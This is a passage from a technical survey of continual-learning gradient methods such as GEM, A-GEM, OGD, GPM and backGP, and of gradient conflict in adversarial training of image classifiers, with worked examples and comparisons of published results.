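In a single round of hardening with one set of clean reference images, GEM has only one constraint and gives the same correction as A-GEM. The two methods differ when the reference data cover several abilities. A-GEM computes one gradient on a random batch of stored examples from all the old tasks, so one ability can get worse if another improves enough to compensate. For example, if a chatbot's reference data mixed arithmetic with translation, arithmetic could get worse while translation improved.

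### Memory strength

GEM has another setting, memory strength, that pushes the update beyond the minimum correction. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato describe it as a small constant added to each $v_k$ after the dual is solved. They tried values from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5 for all three datasets. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports that the implementation instead requires every $v_k$ to be at least some value $q$.

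With $q = 0.5$, the two-weight example gives $a + 0.5c = (3, -2)$. To first order, an update along this vector lowers the clean loss by 0.2, whereas the minimum correction left it unchanged. The reduction in the hardening loss shrinks a little further, from 1.25 to 1.2.

Liu and colleagues found that memory strength raised GEM's final accuracy by 1.85 points on one set of MNIST tasks and 1.55 on another. They explain the gain by the small number of stored examples. An update whose inner product is exactly zero on those examples may have a negative one on the full old data, and memory strength makes this less likely by requiring a positive margin. The gap between the stored examples and the full data shrinks as more examples are stored.

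They also say that the lower bound on $v_k$ is equivalent to requiring an inner product above some positive threshold. This is not quite right, because when the conflict is strong enough that $v_k$ already exceeds $q$, the bound has no effect. The inner product is then still zero, with no margin, as in the two-weight example with $q = 0.1$.

The bound applies even when the gradients don't conflict, so with $q = 0.5$ every update includes at least half of each reference gradient. GEM in this form is therefore partly replay, and its results can't all be credited to the constraint.

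Liu and colleagues propose splitting the stored examples into groups, or the weights into blocks, and applying a separate constraint to each part, which tightens protection without relying only on memory strength. Splitting the weights needs no extra gradient computations, while using ten groups of examples needs ten times as many. Both versions gave a better trade-off between old and new tasks than memory strength did.

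### The original GEM experiments

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained small networks on 20 tasks in a row and showed them each example only once. They made two series of tasks from MNIST. In one, each task shuffled the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way, and in the other, each task rotated the digits by a fixed angle. Each MNIST task had 1,000 training examples. A third series split CIFAR-100 into 20 groups of five classes, with 2,500 examples per group.

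They measured backward transfer, the accuracy on an old task after all training minus the accuracy just after the network learned it, averaged over tasks. A negative value means forgetting. The table gives their MNIST results, with backward transfer in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, reshuffled | Backward transfer | Accuracy, rotated | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 60.2% | −19.8 | 53.1% | −9.0 |
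| Elastic weight consolidation | 61.9% | −16.5 | 54.6% | −20.5 |
| Separate input layer for each task | 75.6% | −2.8 | 75.9% | −2.4 |
| GEM | 82.6% | +2.5 | 86.1% | +0.5 |

GEM therefore prevented forgetting on average and slightly improved accuracy on the old tasks, probably because the networks had learned so little at first. On the reshuffled digits, accuracy on the first task rose from 72.9% just after training on it to 80.2% by the end. A fully trained, deployed classifier has much less room for such gains.

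GEM also stored a lot of data. The MNIST results used 5,120 stored examples, about a quarter of all the training data. On CIFAR-100, the same number was about a tenth of the data and gave 65.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 57.9% with 1,280 stored examples. With 200, or ten per task, it was 48.7%, only slightly more than the 46.3% that ordinary training reached with no stored examples.

Repeated passes through each task made forgetting worse. With five passes on the rotated digits, ordinary training had a backward transfer of −40 points and GEM had −2. GEM and joint training both reached 89% accuracy in this setting. With only one pass, GEM scored higher than joint training, 86% against 83%. However, GEM reused its stored examples at every step while joint training saw each example once, so joint training was not an upper limit there.

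Training took 77 seconds on the reshuffled digits and 135 on the rotated ones, compared with 11 seconds for ordinary training. Most of the extra time went into computing a gradient for every old task at every step.

### Cheaper and more flexible versions

A-GEM avoids most of this computation by using one reference gradient instead of up to 19. Chaudhry and colleagues tested it on similar series of 20 tasks, using three to choose settings and 17 for the results. They trained the networks with one pass through the data and stored 250 examples per MNIST task and 65 per CIFAR-100 task. Forgetting is in percentage points.

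| Method | MNIST accuracy | Forgetting | Training time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Forgetting | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 47.9% | 51 | 186 s | 42.9% | 25 | 105 s |
| GEM | 89.5% | 6 | 3,442 s | 61.2% | 6 | 5,238 s |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 6 | 477 s | 62.3% | 7 | 449 s |
| Joint training | 95.3% | – | – | 68.3% | – | – |

A-GEM was about as accurate as GEM and took between a twelfth and a seventh of the time. The paper claims that A-GEM is about 100 times faster, but its timings do not support this.

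GEM's separate constraints had a clear advantage only on the stored examples. On CIFAR-100, the worst-hit old task lost 5 points on its stored examples with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. On test images, the worst loss was 14 points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. This supports Liu and colleagues' explanation, since most of the extra protection did not carry over to new data.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, point out a limitation that GEM and A-GEM share. Both methods add some multiple of the reference gradients to the update $g$, but the weight on $g$ is always 1, even if the network has already learned the new task well and is doing badly on the old ones. A-GEM also does not use the reference gradient when there is no conflict, so it repairs earlier damage only incidentally.

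MEGA instead weights the gradients according to the current losses. In its simpler version, the reference gradient's weight is the old loss divided by the new loss. Once the new loss falls below a chosen level, the program trains only on the stored examples. A second version rotates the update towards whichever task has the higher loss. This version reached 91.21% on the reshuffled MNIST tasks and 66.12% on CIFAR-100, about two and four points above the A-GEM results in the table.

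MEGA does not guarantee that an individual step is safe, which could matter at the start of hardening, when the clean loss is low and the loss on attacked images is high. MEGA then gives the clean gradient little weight. If the clean loss were a tenth of the hardening loss, the update in the two-weight example would be $a + 0.1c = (2.2, -2.8)$. Its inner product with $c$ is −1.2, so the clean loss would still rise, though by less than without correction.

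### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) prevents movement along its stored gradients in either direction. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues designed it in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) to keep the network's outputs on old examples unchanged. After the network learns a task, OGD samples that task's examples and computes the gradient of each example's correct-class score with respect to the weights. It stores these gradients and subtracts from every later update any component that lies along them.

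To do this without subtracting the same component twice, the program first converts the stored gradients into perpendicular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ that cover the same directions. The corrected vector is

$$z = g - \sum_i \frac{\langle g, v_i\rangle}{\langle v_i, v_i\rangle}\, v_i.$$

The inner product of $z$ with $g$ equals $\|z\|^2$, so unless $z$ is zero, a small enough step still lowers the new loss.

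OGD uses gradients of the scores because gradients of the loss carry little information about well-learned examples. When the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, but changes to the weights can still considerably change the score and the network's later predictions.

OGD differs from A-GEM when the old and new goals agree. Suppose the new gradient in the two-weight example is $(3, -1)$, and $c = (2, 2)$ is the direction to protect. Their inner product is 4, so A-GEM uses $(3, -1)$ unchanged and the old loss falls. OGD changes the vector to $(2, -2)$, which removes that improvement. If a second stored gradient were not parallel to $c$, OGD would allow no movement in this two-weight network.

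OGD keeps no old examples, which may help with privacy, but it therefore can't recompute its stored gradients as the weights change. These gradients are accurate only near the old weights, and Farajtabar and colleagues found that large step sizes made the method worse for this reason. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting in which these gradients stay constant during training. They also stress that changes in the gradients affect how well the method works in practice.

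In the original experiments, OGD's stricter rule protected the oldest task less well than A-GEM did. Farajtabar and colleagues trained a network on five reshuffled versions of MNIST, with five passes through each. Final accuracy on the first version was 79.5% with OGD, 85.5% with A-GEM and 60.6% with ordinary training. A-GEM may have done better because it recomputes its reference gradient at the current weights. On the second version, OGD was slightly better, with 88.9% against 87.0%.

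### Gradient Projection Memory

Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) protects the inputs that each layer receives. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from the fact that a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ measures the error at the layer's output. Each row of this gradient is a multiple of the input, so ordinary training can only change the weights along directions that appear in the inputs.

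If a weight change $\Delta W$ maps an old input to zero, the layer responds to that input exactly as before:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W\,x = Wx.$$

For example, a layer with one output and weights $(3, 1)$ gives $3 + 2 = 5$ for the old input $(1, 2)$. Changing the weights by $(2, -1)$ makes them $(5, 0)$, and the output is still 5. A new input $(1, 0)$ now gives 5 instead of 3, so the layer can learn something new without changing its response to the old input.

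The protection extends through the whole network if every layer satisfies this condition. When the first layer's output stays the same, the second layer receives the same input, and so on up to the final output. Unlike the constraint in GEM, this condition provides protection for steps of any size.

GPM puts the idea into practice as follows:

1. After the network learns a task, run a random sample of that task's examples through it and record the inputs to each layer.
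2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in those inputs. Keep enough of them to capture a chosen share, such as 95% or 99%.
3. Store these directions as the columns of a matrix $M$.
4. During later training, replace each layer's gradient $\nabla W$ with $\nabla W - \nabla W M M^{\top}$, which maps every input in the stored directions to zero.
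5. After each new task, add the directions that $M$ does not yet contain.

The protection is approximate because old inputs also vary a little along the directions left out in step 2. Keeping more directions reduces forgetting but leaves less freedom to learn.

Saha and colleagues compared the methods on ten reshuffled versions of MNIST, with five passes through each. Backward transfer is again in percentage points.

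| Method | Accuracy | Backward transfer | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 83.38% | −15 | 1,639 s |
| A-GEM | 83.56% | −14 | 445 s |
| OGD | 82.56% | −14 | 1,658 s |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 89.97% | −4 | 645 s |
| GPM | 93.91% | −3 | 245 s |
| Joint training | 96.70% | – | – |

GEM did much worse here than in its original experiments, where it forgot nothing on average and easily beat elastic weight consolidation. This is partly because Saha and colleagues made five passes over the data instead of one and limited GEM's storage to about the maximum that GPM could use, roughly 800 images in total. Chaudhry and colleagues had also found that elastic weight consolidation needs several passes and a large network to work well. The ranking of these methods therefore depends heavily on the amount of training and storage.

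On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, GPM had no measurable forgetting but reached only 72.48% accuracy, while joint training reached 79.58%. Forgetting cannot explain this seven-point gap. The constraint may have limited new learning, or the network may have lacked the benefit of training on the tasks together.

This CIFAR-100 test was also easier than hardening in one respect. Each task had its own unconstrained final layer, and the network received a task identifier with each image. A hardened classifier must use the same final layer for clean and attacked images, with no identifier to distinguish them.

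### Storage and room to learn

The methods differ greatly in what they store and in how much freedom they leave for new training.

| Method | What it stores | What it rules out | Freedom that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Examples from each old task | Raising the loss on any old task | Fewer directions with each constraint, but usually no loss of dimensions |
| A-GEM | Examples from each old task | Raising the average old loss | Half of all directions |
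| OGD | Gradients as long as the full list of weights | Changing the protected scores | One dimension fewer for each independent gradient |
| GPM | Main input directions for each layer | Changing a layer's response to protected inputs | One input direction fewer for each stored direction |

OGD's storage is the hardest to scale. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task for a network with about 90,000 weights, which comes to 18 million numbers per task. Storing the 200 images instead would have taken less than a hundredth of that. For a language model with 7 billion weights, 200 gradients would contain 1.4 trillion numbers. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) describes storing the gradients for all the old data as prohibitive in deep learning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that computation grows too, because each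 update needs an inner product with every stored gradient.

GPM needs much less memory than OGD, about 400 times less in the MNIST comparison. For a layer with $n$ inputs, it stores at most $n$ directions of $n$ numbers each. That is no more numbers than the layer has weights, if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs.

GPM can run out of directions for new learning. After training on five dissimilar image datasets, it had protected 78% of the available space, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that no new learning is possible once the space is full. OGD uses up its space more slowly relative to the size of the network. In a network with 90,000 weights, storing 200 gradients for each of five tasks removes at most about 1% of the dimensions.

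Each of GEM's inequalities excludes half of all directions but usually doesn't remove a dimension. If 19 reference gradients were all perpendicular, only about one random direction in 524,000 would satisfy every constraint. Consistent with this, Chaudhry and colleagues observed that GEM had to correct almost every update once many tasks had accumulated, while A-GEM made far fewer corrections.

However, the number of free directions is a poor guide to how useful they are for the new task. An attacked image is almost identical to the original, so GPM would remove most of the first layer's gradient during hardening. If the original image lies within the protected directions, only the part of the attacker's change outside them can affect that layer's weights. Later layers may have more room, because small changes to an image can grow as they pass through the network. But strict protection could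 still prevent a classifier from learning the defence, even when most directions are free.

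## Where the first-order constraint fails

GEM's constraint controls only the linear part of the change in the old loss. The loss also curves, meaning that its slope changes as the weights move. Adding a curvature term gives a better estimate:

$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta z) \approx L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle z, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, z^{\top} H z.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. Near a well-trained solution, the loss mostly curves upwards, so the last term adds to the old loss even when the linear term is zero.

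### Curvature and step size

In the earlier network with two weights, the hardening gradient is $a = (2, -3)$, the clean gradient is $c = (2, 2)$ and the corrected vector is $z = (2.5, -2.5)$. If the clean loss has curvature 4 along the first weight and 40 along the second, then $z^{\top} H z = 4 \times 2.5^2 + 40 \times 2.5^2 = 275$. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the clean loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1^2 \times 275 = 1.375$.

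| Vector used for the update | Change in clean loss, step size 0.1 | Change in clean loss, step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, (2, −3) | +2.08 | +0.039 |
| Corrected, (2.5, −2.5) | +1.375 | +0.014 |
| Corrected with memory strength 0.5, (3, −2) | +0.78 | −0.010 |

The correction is designed to remove only linear damage, which at the larger step size accounts for just 0.2 of the 2.08 increase in clean loss. The rest of its advantage is luck, because the corrected update changes the second weight less, and the loss curves sharply along that weight. If the two curvatures were swapped, the corrected update would still raise the clean loss by 1.375, more than the uncorrected update's 1.18.

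The linear term shrinks in proportion to the step size, and the curvature term in proportion to its square. Smaller steps are therefore each much safer, but training needs more of them. Ten steps of 0.01 along $(2.5, -2.5)$ end at the same weights as one step of 0.1, so together they raise the clean loss by the same 1.375.

Small steps help if the training program recomputes the clean gradient each time. After one step of 0.01, the clean gradient is already $(1.9, 3.0)$, and the old corrected vector conflicts with it. If the program corrects every step against the current clean gradient while the hardening gradient stays at $(2, -3)$, ten steps raise the clean loss by only about 0.044. They lower the hardening loss by 0.84 instead of 1.25, so the extra protection reduces hardening progress by about a third.

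### Sharp directions of the old loss

After training, a large network's loss is nearly flat along most of the millions of directions in which its weights can move. Curvature would therefore rarely do much harm if new updates pointed in random directions. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the directions of new updates are in fact random.

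They trained networks on one task and estimated the curvature of its loss. Then they started training on a second task without any protection against forgetting. For each direction of curvature $v_i$ (an eigenvector of the Hessian), they measured what share of the update $\Delta$ lay along it:

$$p_i = \frac{\langle v_i, \Delta\rangle^2}{\|v_i\|^2\,\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

Nearly 10% of the update lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, more than 160 times the share expected by chance. This has been called adversarial alignment, because the update changes the weights in roughly the way an attacker changes the pixels of an image.

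A second measure compares the curvature damage from an update with the average damage from a random step of the same length. With $d$ weights, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{d\;\Delta^{\top} H \Delta}{\mathrm{tr}(H)\,\|\Delta\|^2},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A value of 1 means that the update does no more damage than a random step. In the two-weight example, the corrected vector has an α of exactly 1 and no vector can exceed 1.8. In the real networks, α was around 1,000.

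The alignment appeared when both tasks used CIFAR-100 images, and also when the tasks were as different as classifying images and then judging the sentiment of sentences.

Peng and colleagues also compared the actual rise in the old loss with estimates based on its slope and curvature. The first-order estimate captured little of the rise and sometimes predicted a fall. Adding curvature captured much of the early rise, but a gap remained, so higher-order terms mattered too. Random steps caused almost no forgetting.

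The first-order estimate fails because the loss gradient of a well-trained model is close to zero. Peng and colleagues infer from this that avoiding conflict with old gradients can prevent only a little forgetting. Their inference is convincing for a gradient measured once, at the old weights, but less so for GEM and A-GEM, which recompute it. Once the weights have moved, the recomputed gradient reflects the curvature they have moved through, which is why the ten small corrected steps did so little damage. The first few steps remain a problem because a reference gradient near zero gives almost no information about which directions cause forgetting. OGD partly avoids this by storing gradients of the scores instead of the loss.

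### Why updates and sharp directions align

The proposed explanation is that old training leaves weights that confine later updates mostly to the few directions in which the old loss is sharp. A layer's gradient combines the layer's input, which has come forward through the earlier layers, with an error signal, which has come backward through the later ones. Training tends to make the weight matrices nearly low-rank, meaning they pass a few directions strongly and almost block the rest. The new task's inputs and errors pass through these matrices, so its gradient lies mostly in a small part of weight space. The sharp directions of the old loss depend on the same matrices and lie in the same part.

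Peng and colleagues proved a version of this for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. For the first step of new training, with $n$ inputs, the bound is approximately

$$\alpha \gtrsim \frac{d}{2\,n\,r},$$

where $r$ is the effective number of directions that the other layers let through. A network with one layer has no other layers to restrict anything, so $r = n$ and the bound is only 0.5. With two layers, 784 inputs and ten equally strong directions, it is about 78. Their experiments on MNIST showed a similar jump in alignment between one layer and two.

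The proof assumes that the new inputs are a random rotation of the old ones and covers only the first step. The measurements show that alignment occurs in ordinary nonlinear networks, but not that low-rank weights cause it. Hardening also differs from the setting in the proof, because attacked images are almost identical to the old images.

### What gradient projection leaves behind

GPM and related methods address only the forward part of the alignment, which comes from each layer's inputs, and leave the error signal unchanged. This matters most in the first layers, where the input has passed through few or no weights but the error signal has passed back through nearly the whole network.

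The error signal matters because GPM's protection is inexact, and updates can still do damage through the input directions it leaves out. In the experiments, one such projection method reduced alignment from about 1,000 to about 100. The projected updates were much less damaging than unprojected ones, but still far more damaging than random ones.

The proposed repair, backGP, adds a second projection on the error side. The program records the gradients of the old loss with respect to each layer's outputs and finds their main directions, which are the output changes that would affect the old loss most. It then replaces the layer's gradient $\nabla W$ with

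$$B\,\nabla W\,F,$$

where $F$ removes the main directions of the old inputs, as in GPM, and $B$ removes the sensitive output directions.

Peng and colleagues tested backGP together with a regularizer that pushes weight matrices away from low rank. The table gives backward transfer in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-100 in 20 parts, accuracy | Backward transfer | TinyImageNet in 25 parts, accuracy | Backward transfer |
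|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 69.95% | −18.14 | 59.74% | −13.73 |
| GPM with regularizer | 77.56% | −14.89 | 63.49% | −13.55 |
| GPM with regularizer and backGP | 89.75% | −0.35 | 72.70% | −0.06 |

According to the abstract, backGP reduces forgetting by 10.8 points and raises accuracy by 12.7, averaged over three projection methods and three benchmarks, but these figures include the effect of the regularizer. Adding backGP to networks that already had the regularizer reduced forgetting by 8.1 points and raised accuracy by 5.9. It also cut about two points from the accuracy on each new task, measured just after training on it, because the second projection leaves the network less freedom to learn.

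GPM forgot much more here than in its original tests, where Saha and colleagues found no measurable forgetting on CIFAR-100, partly because of how Peng and colleagues chose its settings. They tuned the projections for final accuracy with the regularizer switched on, favored new learning when results were close, and then reused the same settings for plain GPM. Stricter settings would probably have reduced the forgetting that backGP repaired, but would also have limited new learning. As in GPM's original test, each task also had its own final layer, so backGP remains untested in the harder case that hardening creates, where the final layer is shared.

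### The stability gap

Researchers usually measure forgetting only after training on each new task has finished. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) measured accuracy after every weight update. A network trained with replay on 20 groups of classes from Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had a final accuracy that averaged 32.9% over all the groups. But the lowest accuracy on each old group, at any point after the network had learned it, averaged 0.5%.

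De Lange and colleagues found that performance on old tasks collapsed at the start of new training and then partly recovered. They called this the stability gap. It occurred with replay, GEM, distillation and penalties on weight change, and it was larger when successive tasks were less alike. Infrequent testing hides part of the collapse. When they tested only every 1,000 updates, the average minimum appeared to be 3.6%.

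Better replay cannot eliminate the stability gap. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) kept all the old data and trained on old and new tasks together, but accuracy on the first task still dropped sharply whenever a new task arrived. According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), other researchers have found the same pattern in language models during continued pre-training.

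The suspected cause of the gap is that a network does badly on new data at first, which produces large gradients and weight changes. *Chunking* (2023) found performance drops even when the new data came from the same source as the old, so the gap can occur without a change of task.

The network may be able to reach the same final weights without the collapse. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) trained simulated controllers to balance a pole. Each new task mixed the controller's sensor readings in a different way, and training always drew equally on every task so far. All four learning algorithms showed a stability gap. The researchers also tested weights along a straight line between the solutions before and after each new task. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed nearly level along the line, although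 it had dropped sharply during training. For the other two, it dropped along the line as well.

The gap is harmless to a developer who releases only the finished model, provided clean accuracy recovers fully. A short hardening run is riskier because it might end before that recovery, making the loss permanent. Plotting clean accuracy throughout the run would reveal this. Starting with a small learning rate, as Jeddi and colleagues did, should also help because it limits the size of the steps when gradients are largest. For models that keep learning while in use, De Lange and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the incoming data could deliberately trigger a collapse.

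### Replay compared with gradient constraints

In experiments by De Lange and colleagues, GEM had a considerably larger stability gap than replay, even though it rejects steps that raise the old loss to first order. Hess and colleagues argue that GEM makes poor use of its stored examples because it uses them only to limit updates for the new task, when it could also train on them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected a network trained directly on such a small sample to overfit, but later work found this to be less harmful than they assumed.

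In the two-weight example, replay that weights the clean and hardening losses equally uses the vector $(a + c)/2 = (2, -0.5)$. With a step size of 0.1, this lowers the clean loss by 0.17 even after the curvature term is included, whereas the constrained update raised it by 1.375. However, replay hardens the model more slowly, reducing the hardening loss by 0.55 to first order, compared with 1.25 for the constrained update.

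The two methods can also be combined by applying the constraint to the replay gradient. In the example, this would change nothing because the replay vector already has a positive inner product with $c$. The constraint would take effect only if the inner product of $a$ and $c$ were below −8, and it is −2.

Hess and colleagues published their plan for testing the combination before they ran the experiments. Every method had the same stored examples except joint training, which kept all the data. The table shows two of their four benchmarks: MNIST digits at three rotations, and CIFAR-100 images in five tasks that share the same 20 labels. The learning rate was 0.1 for the digits and 0.01 for the images. "Lowest" is each old task's minimum accuracy after the network had learned it, averaged over the old tasks.

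| Method | Digits, final | Digits, lowest | Images, final | Images, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8% | 20.9% | 36.9% | 11.6% |
| A-GEM | 65.2% | 33.0% | 37.2% | 12.9% |
| GEM | 91.8% | 43.6% | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Replay | 91.9% | 83.1% | 46.2% | 32.6% |
| Replay with A-GEM | 91.8% | 82.5% | 46.2% | 30.8% |
| Replay with GEM | 93.7% | 84.1% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| Joint training | 97.5% | 86.7% | 50.2% | 41.0% |

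A-GEM did much worse than replay on both benchmarks. Adding it to replay made no clear difference, probably in part because replay gradients rarely break the constraint. In a single-pass version of the image test, A-GEM did not correct any replay updates.

On the digits, GEM matched replay's final accuracy, but its accuracy dropped much further before recovering. Only joint training did better than GEM and replay combined. On the images, GEM did worse than even ordinary training, and combining it with replay gave much worse results than replay alone.

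Memory strength explains at least part of this failure. Hess and colleagues used the standard value of 0.5. When they varied it for replay with GEM, the collapse on the images disappeared at values below 0.05, but higher values helped on the digits. They also found that GEM's official code applies memory strength only on steps where the update conflicts with at least one old task. The extra weight on old gradients therefore switches on and off abruptly during training instead of acting as steady replay.

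Smaller steps greatly reduced GEM's temporary drop in accuracy on the digits, as expected from the curvature term. Its lowest accuracy rose from 43.6% at a learning rate of 0.1 to 55.9% at 0.01 and 84.6% at 0.001, while its final accuracy stayed between 90.8% and 92.4%. The lowest accuracy under ordinary training rose only from 20.9% to 31.2%. At the smallest learning rate, GEM's lowest accuracy was about the same as replay's and its final accuracy was three points higher, although replay did better at larger rates. So the constraint can work well on an easy problem when the steps are small enough.

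Momentum, which adds a share of earlier updates to each new one, may have made GEM's collapse worse. Hess and colleagues corrected the gradient first and then applied momentum of 0.9, so the step the network took could still break the constraint. In the two-weight example with steps of 0.01, the second step would have an inner product of about −2.5 with the current clean gradient. Checking the final update as well as the gradient would catch such violations.

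The constraints do not save computing time either. On one pass through CIFAR-100, training took 59 seconds with replay, 62 with replay and A-GEM, and 252 with replay and GEM. A-GEM alone should take about as long as replay, since both compute one gradient on new data and one on stored data at each step. Hess and colleagues also added A-GEM to two stronger replay methods and found no consistent gain.

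This comparison does not cover methods like GPM. Peng and colleagues list A-GEM at 49.57% and GPM at 76.79% on CIFAR-100 split into ten parts, but they took the A-GEM result from another group's experiments with a different network, and they did not include plain replay. It is still unknown whether GPM or backGP would beat replay with equal memory and computing time.

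## Clean and adversarial gradients during adversarial training

GEM and A-GEM correct an update only when it conflicts with the gradient on the reference data, so they are useful for hardening only if the gradient on attacked images often has a negative inner product with the gradient on clean images. Researchers have measured how these gradients interact in image classifiers and have tried new ways of combining them.

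### How the gradients diverge as attacks get stronger

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measure conflict by

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,(1-\cos\varphi),$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean images, $g_a$ is the gradient on attacked images and $\varphi$ is the angle between them. They intend a small μ to mean that both losses have nearly converged and that the gradients agree.

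This definition of conflict is much broader than a negative inner product. In the two-weight network from earlier, the clean gradient $(2, 2)$ and the hardening gradient $(2, -3)$ give a μ of 12.2. Replacing the hardening gradient with $(3, -1)$ still gives a μ of 4.9, even though its inner product with the clean gradient is positive and GEM would not change the update. μ also depends on the gradients' lengths, so doubling both makes it four times as large without changing the angle between them.

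Xue and colleagues prove an upper limit on μ that rises with the strength of the attack. If the attacker changes an image by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient changes roughly in proportion:

$$g_a \approx g_c + J\delta,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the clean gradient responds to changes in the pixels. It follows that

$$\mu \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|J\delta\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

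with $\lambda$ the largest eigenvalue of $J^{\top}J$. Doubling the size of the attack therefore makes the limit four times as high, though μ itself may stay well below it.

The same approximation gives a condition for conflict in GEM's sense. The inner product of the two gradients is

$$\langle g_a, g_c\rangle \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|g_a\|^2 + \|g_c\|^2 - \|J\delta\|^2\right).$$

The clean and adversarial gradients conflict, meaning their inner product is negative, only when the attack changes the gradient by an amount that is large compared with the gradients. A very weak attack barely changes the gradient, so it cannot cause conflict unless the clean gradient is close to zero.

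To test the theorem, Xue and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2. The worst attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula, so no weakness in the attack could distort the result. As they raised ε from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost quadratically, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. They conclude that conflict harms accuracy. But a stronger attack also makes the classification problem harder, which could increase conflict and lower accuracy without one causing the other.

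### Combining the gradients by angle

Adversarial training often minimises a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses, with weights that stay fixed throughout. Xue and colleagues instead set a target γ for the cosine of the angle between the update and the clean gradient. When the cosine between the two original gradients is at or below γ, their method, CA-AT, uses

$$z = g_a + k\,g_c, \qquad k = \frac{\|g_a\|}{\|g_c\|}\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\sin\varphi - \cos\varphi\right).$$

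The method adds just enough of the clean gradient to reach the target angle. When the cosine is already above γ, it uses the clean gradient alone.

With γ = 0, the formula reduces to A-GEM's projection for conflicting gradients. Xue and colleagues mostly used 0.8 or 0.9, which limits the angle to at most about 37 or 26 degrees, compared with 90 for A-GEM. In the two-weight example, γ = 0.8 gives $k = 1.92$ and $z = (5.83, 0.83)$. With a step size of 0.1, this lowers the clean loss by 1.33 and the hardening loss by 0.92, to first order. A-GEM's correction leaves the clean loss unchanged and lowers the hardening loss by 1.25.

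CA-AT is therefore closer to replay with a changing weight than to a constraint that guards against damage. In this example, the clean gradient gets nearly twice the weight of the adversarial one. The weight also changes abruptly when the cosine crosses γ. Just below γ, $k$ is almost zero and the update is nearly all adversarial gradient, but just above γ, the update is all clean gradient.

Xue and colleagues' formula gives zero when the gradients are equal and opposite, just as a plain average does, although they argue that their rule avoids this deadlock. With $\varphi = 180°$ and gradients of equal length, $k = 1$ and the two cancel for any γ below 1.

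The published accuracies look very good at first. The table compares CA-AT at γ = 0.8 with equal fixed weights on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Test | CA-AT | Equal fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.59% | 82.39% |
| PGD, ε = 8 | 74.42% | 47.03% |
| PGD, ε = 32 | 70.33% | 38.77% |
| AutoPGD, ε = 8 | 63.01% | 39.96% |
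| AutoPGD, ε = 32 | 44.55% | 15.89% |

The PGD results for CA-AT are hard to believe. Accuracy fell by only four points when the limit ε was made four times as large, although an increase that large should let an attacker fool the network far more often. PGD probably failed to find damaging changes that exist, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. AutoAttack, which is stronger, cut accuracy to 35.17%, less than half the accuracy under PGD at the same ε.

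For comparison, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) reports 83.77% clean accuracy and 42.42% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18. The two groups used different training settings, but CA-AT seems to have gained about three points of clean accuracy and lost seven of robust accuracy. Raising γ to 0.9 increased clean accuracy to 90.09% and reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 24.72%, which looks like the usual trade-off between the two.

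Xue and colleagues checked whether their gains came from misleading gradients by using the Square attack, which queries the network without using its gradients. CA-AT kept 73.44% accuracy, against 68.08% for equal fixed weights. However, an undefended network kept 70.3% in the same test, so the attack was too weak to show that the defence works.

Xue and colleagues also fine-tuned two transformers to recognise birds and dogs, training only small added modules called adapters. CA-AT again gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than fixed weights. Both transformers had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet, so the experiment tested transferring robustness to a new task, not adding it to an undefended model. In the 2025 version of the paper, they recommend adapters over full fine-tuning for large models because the gradient operations require substantial computing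 resources.

### Separate normalisation for clean and attacked images

Waseda and colleagues studied a different conflict. Some defences penalise a network when its internal representations of a clean image and its attacked version differ, which is called invariance regularisation. The basic loss is

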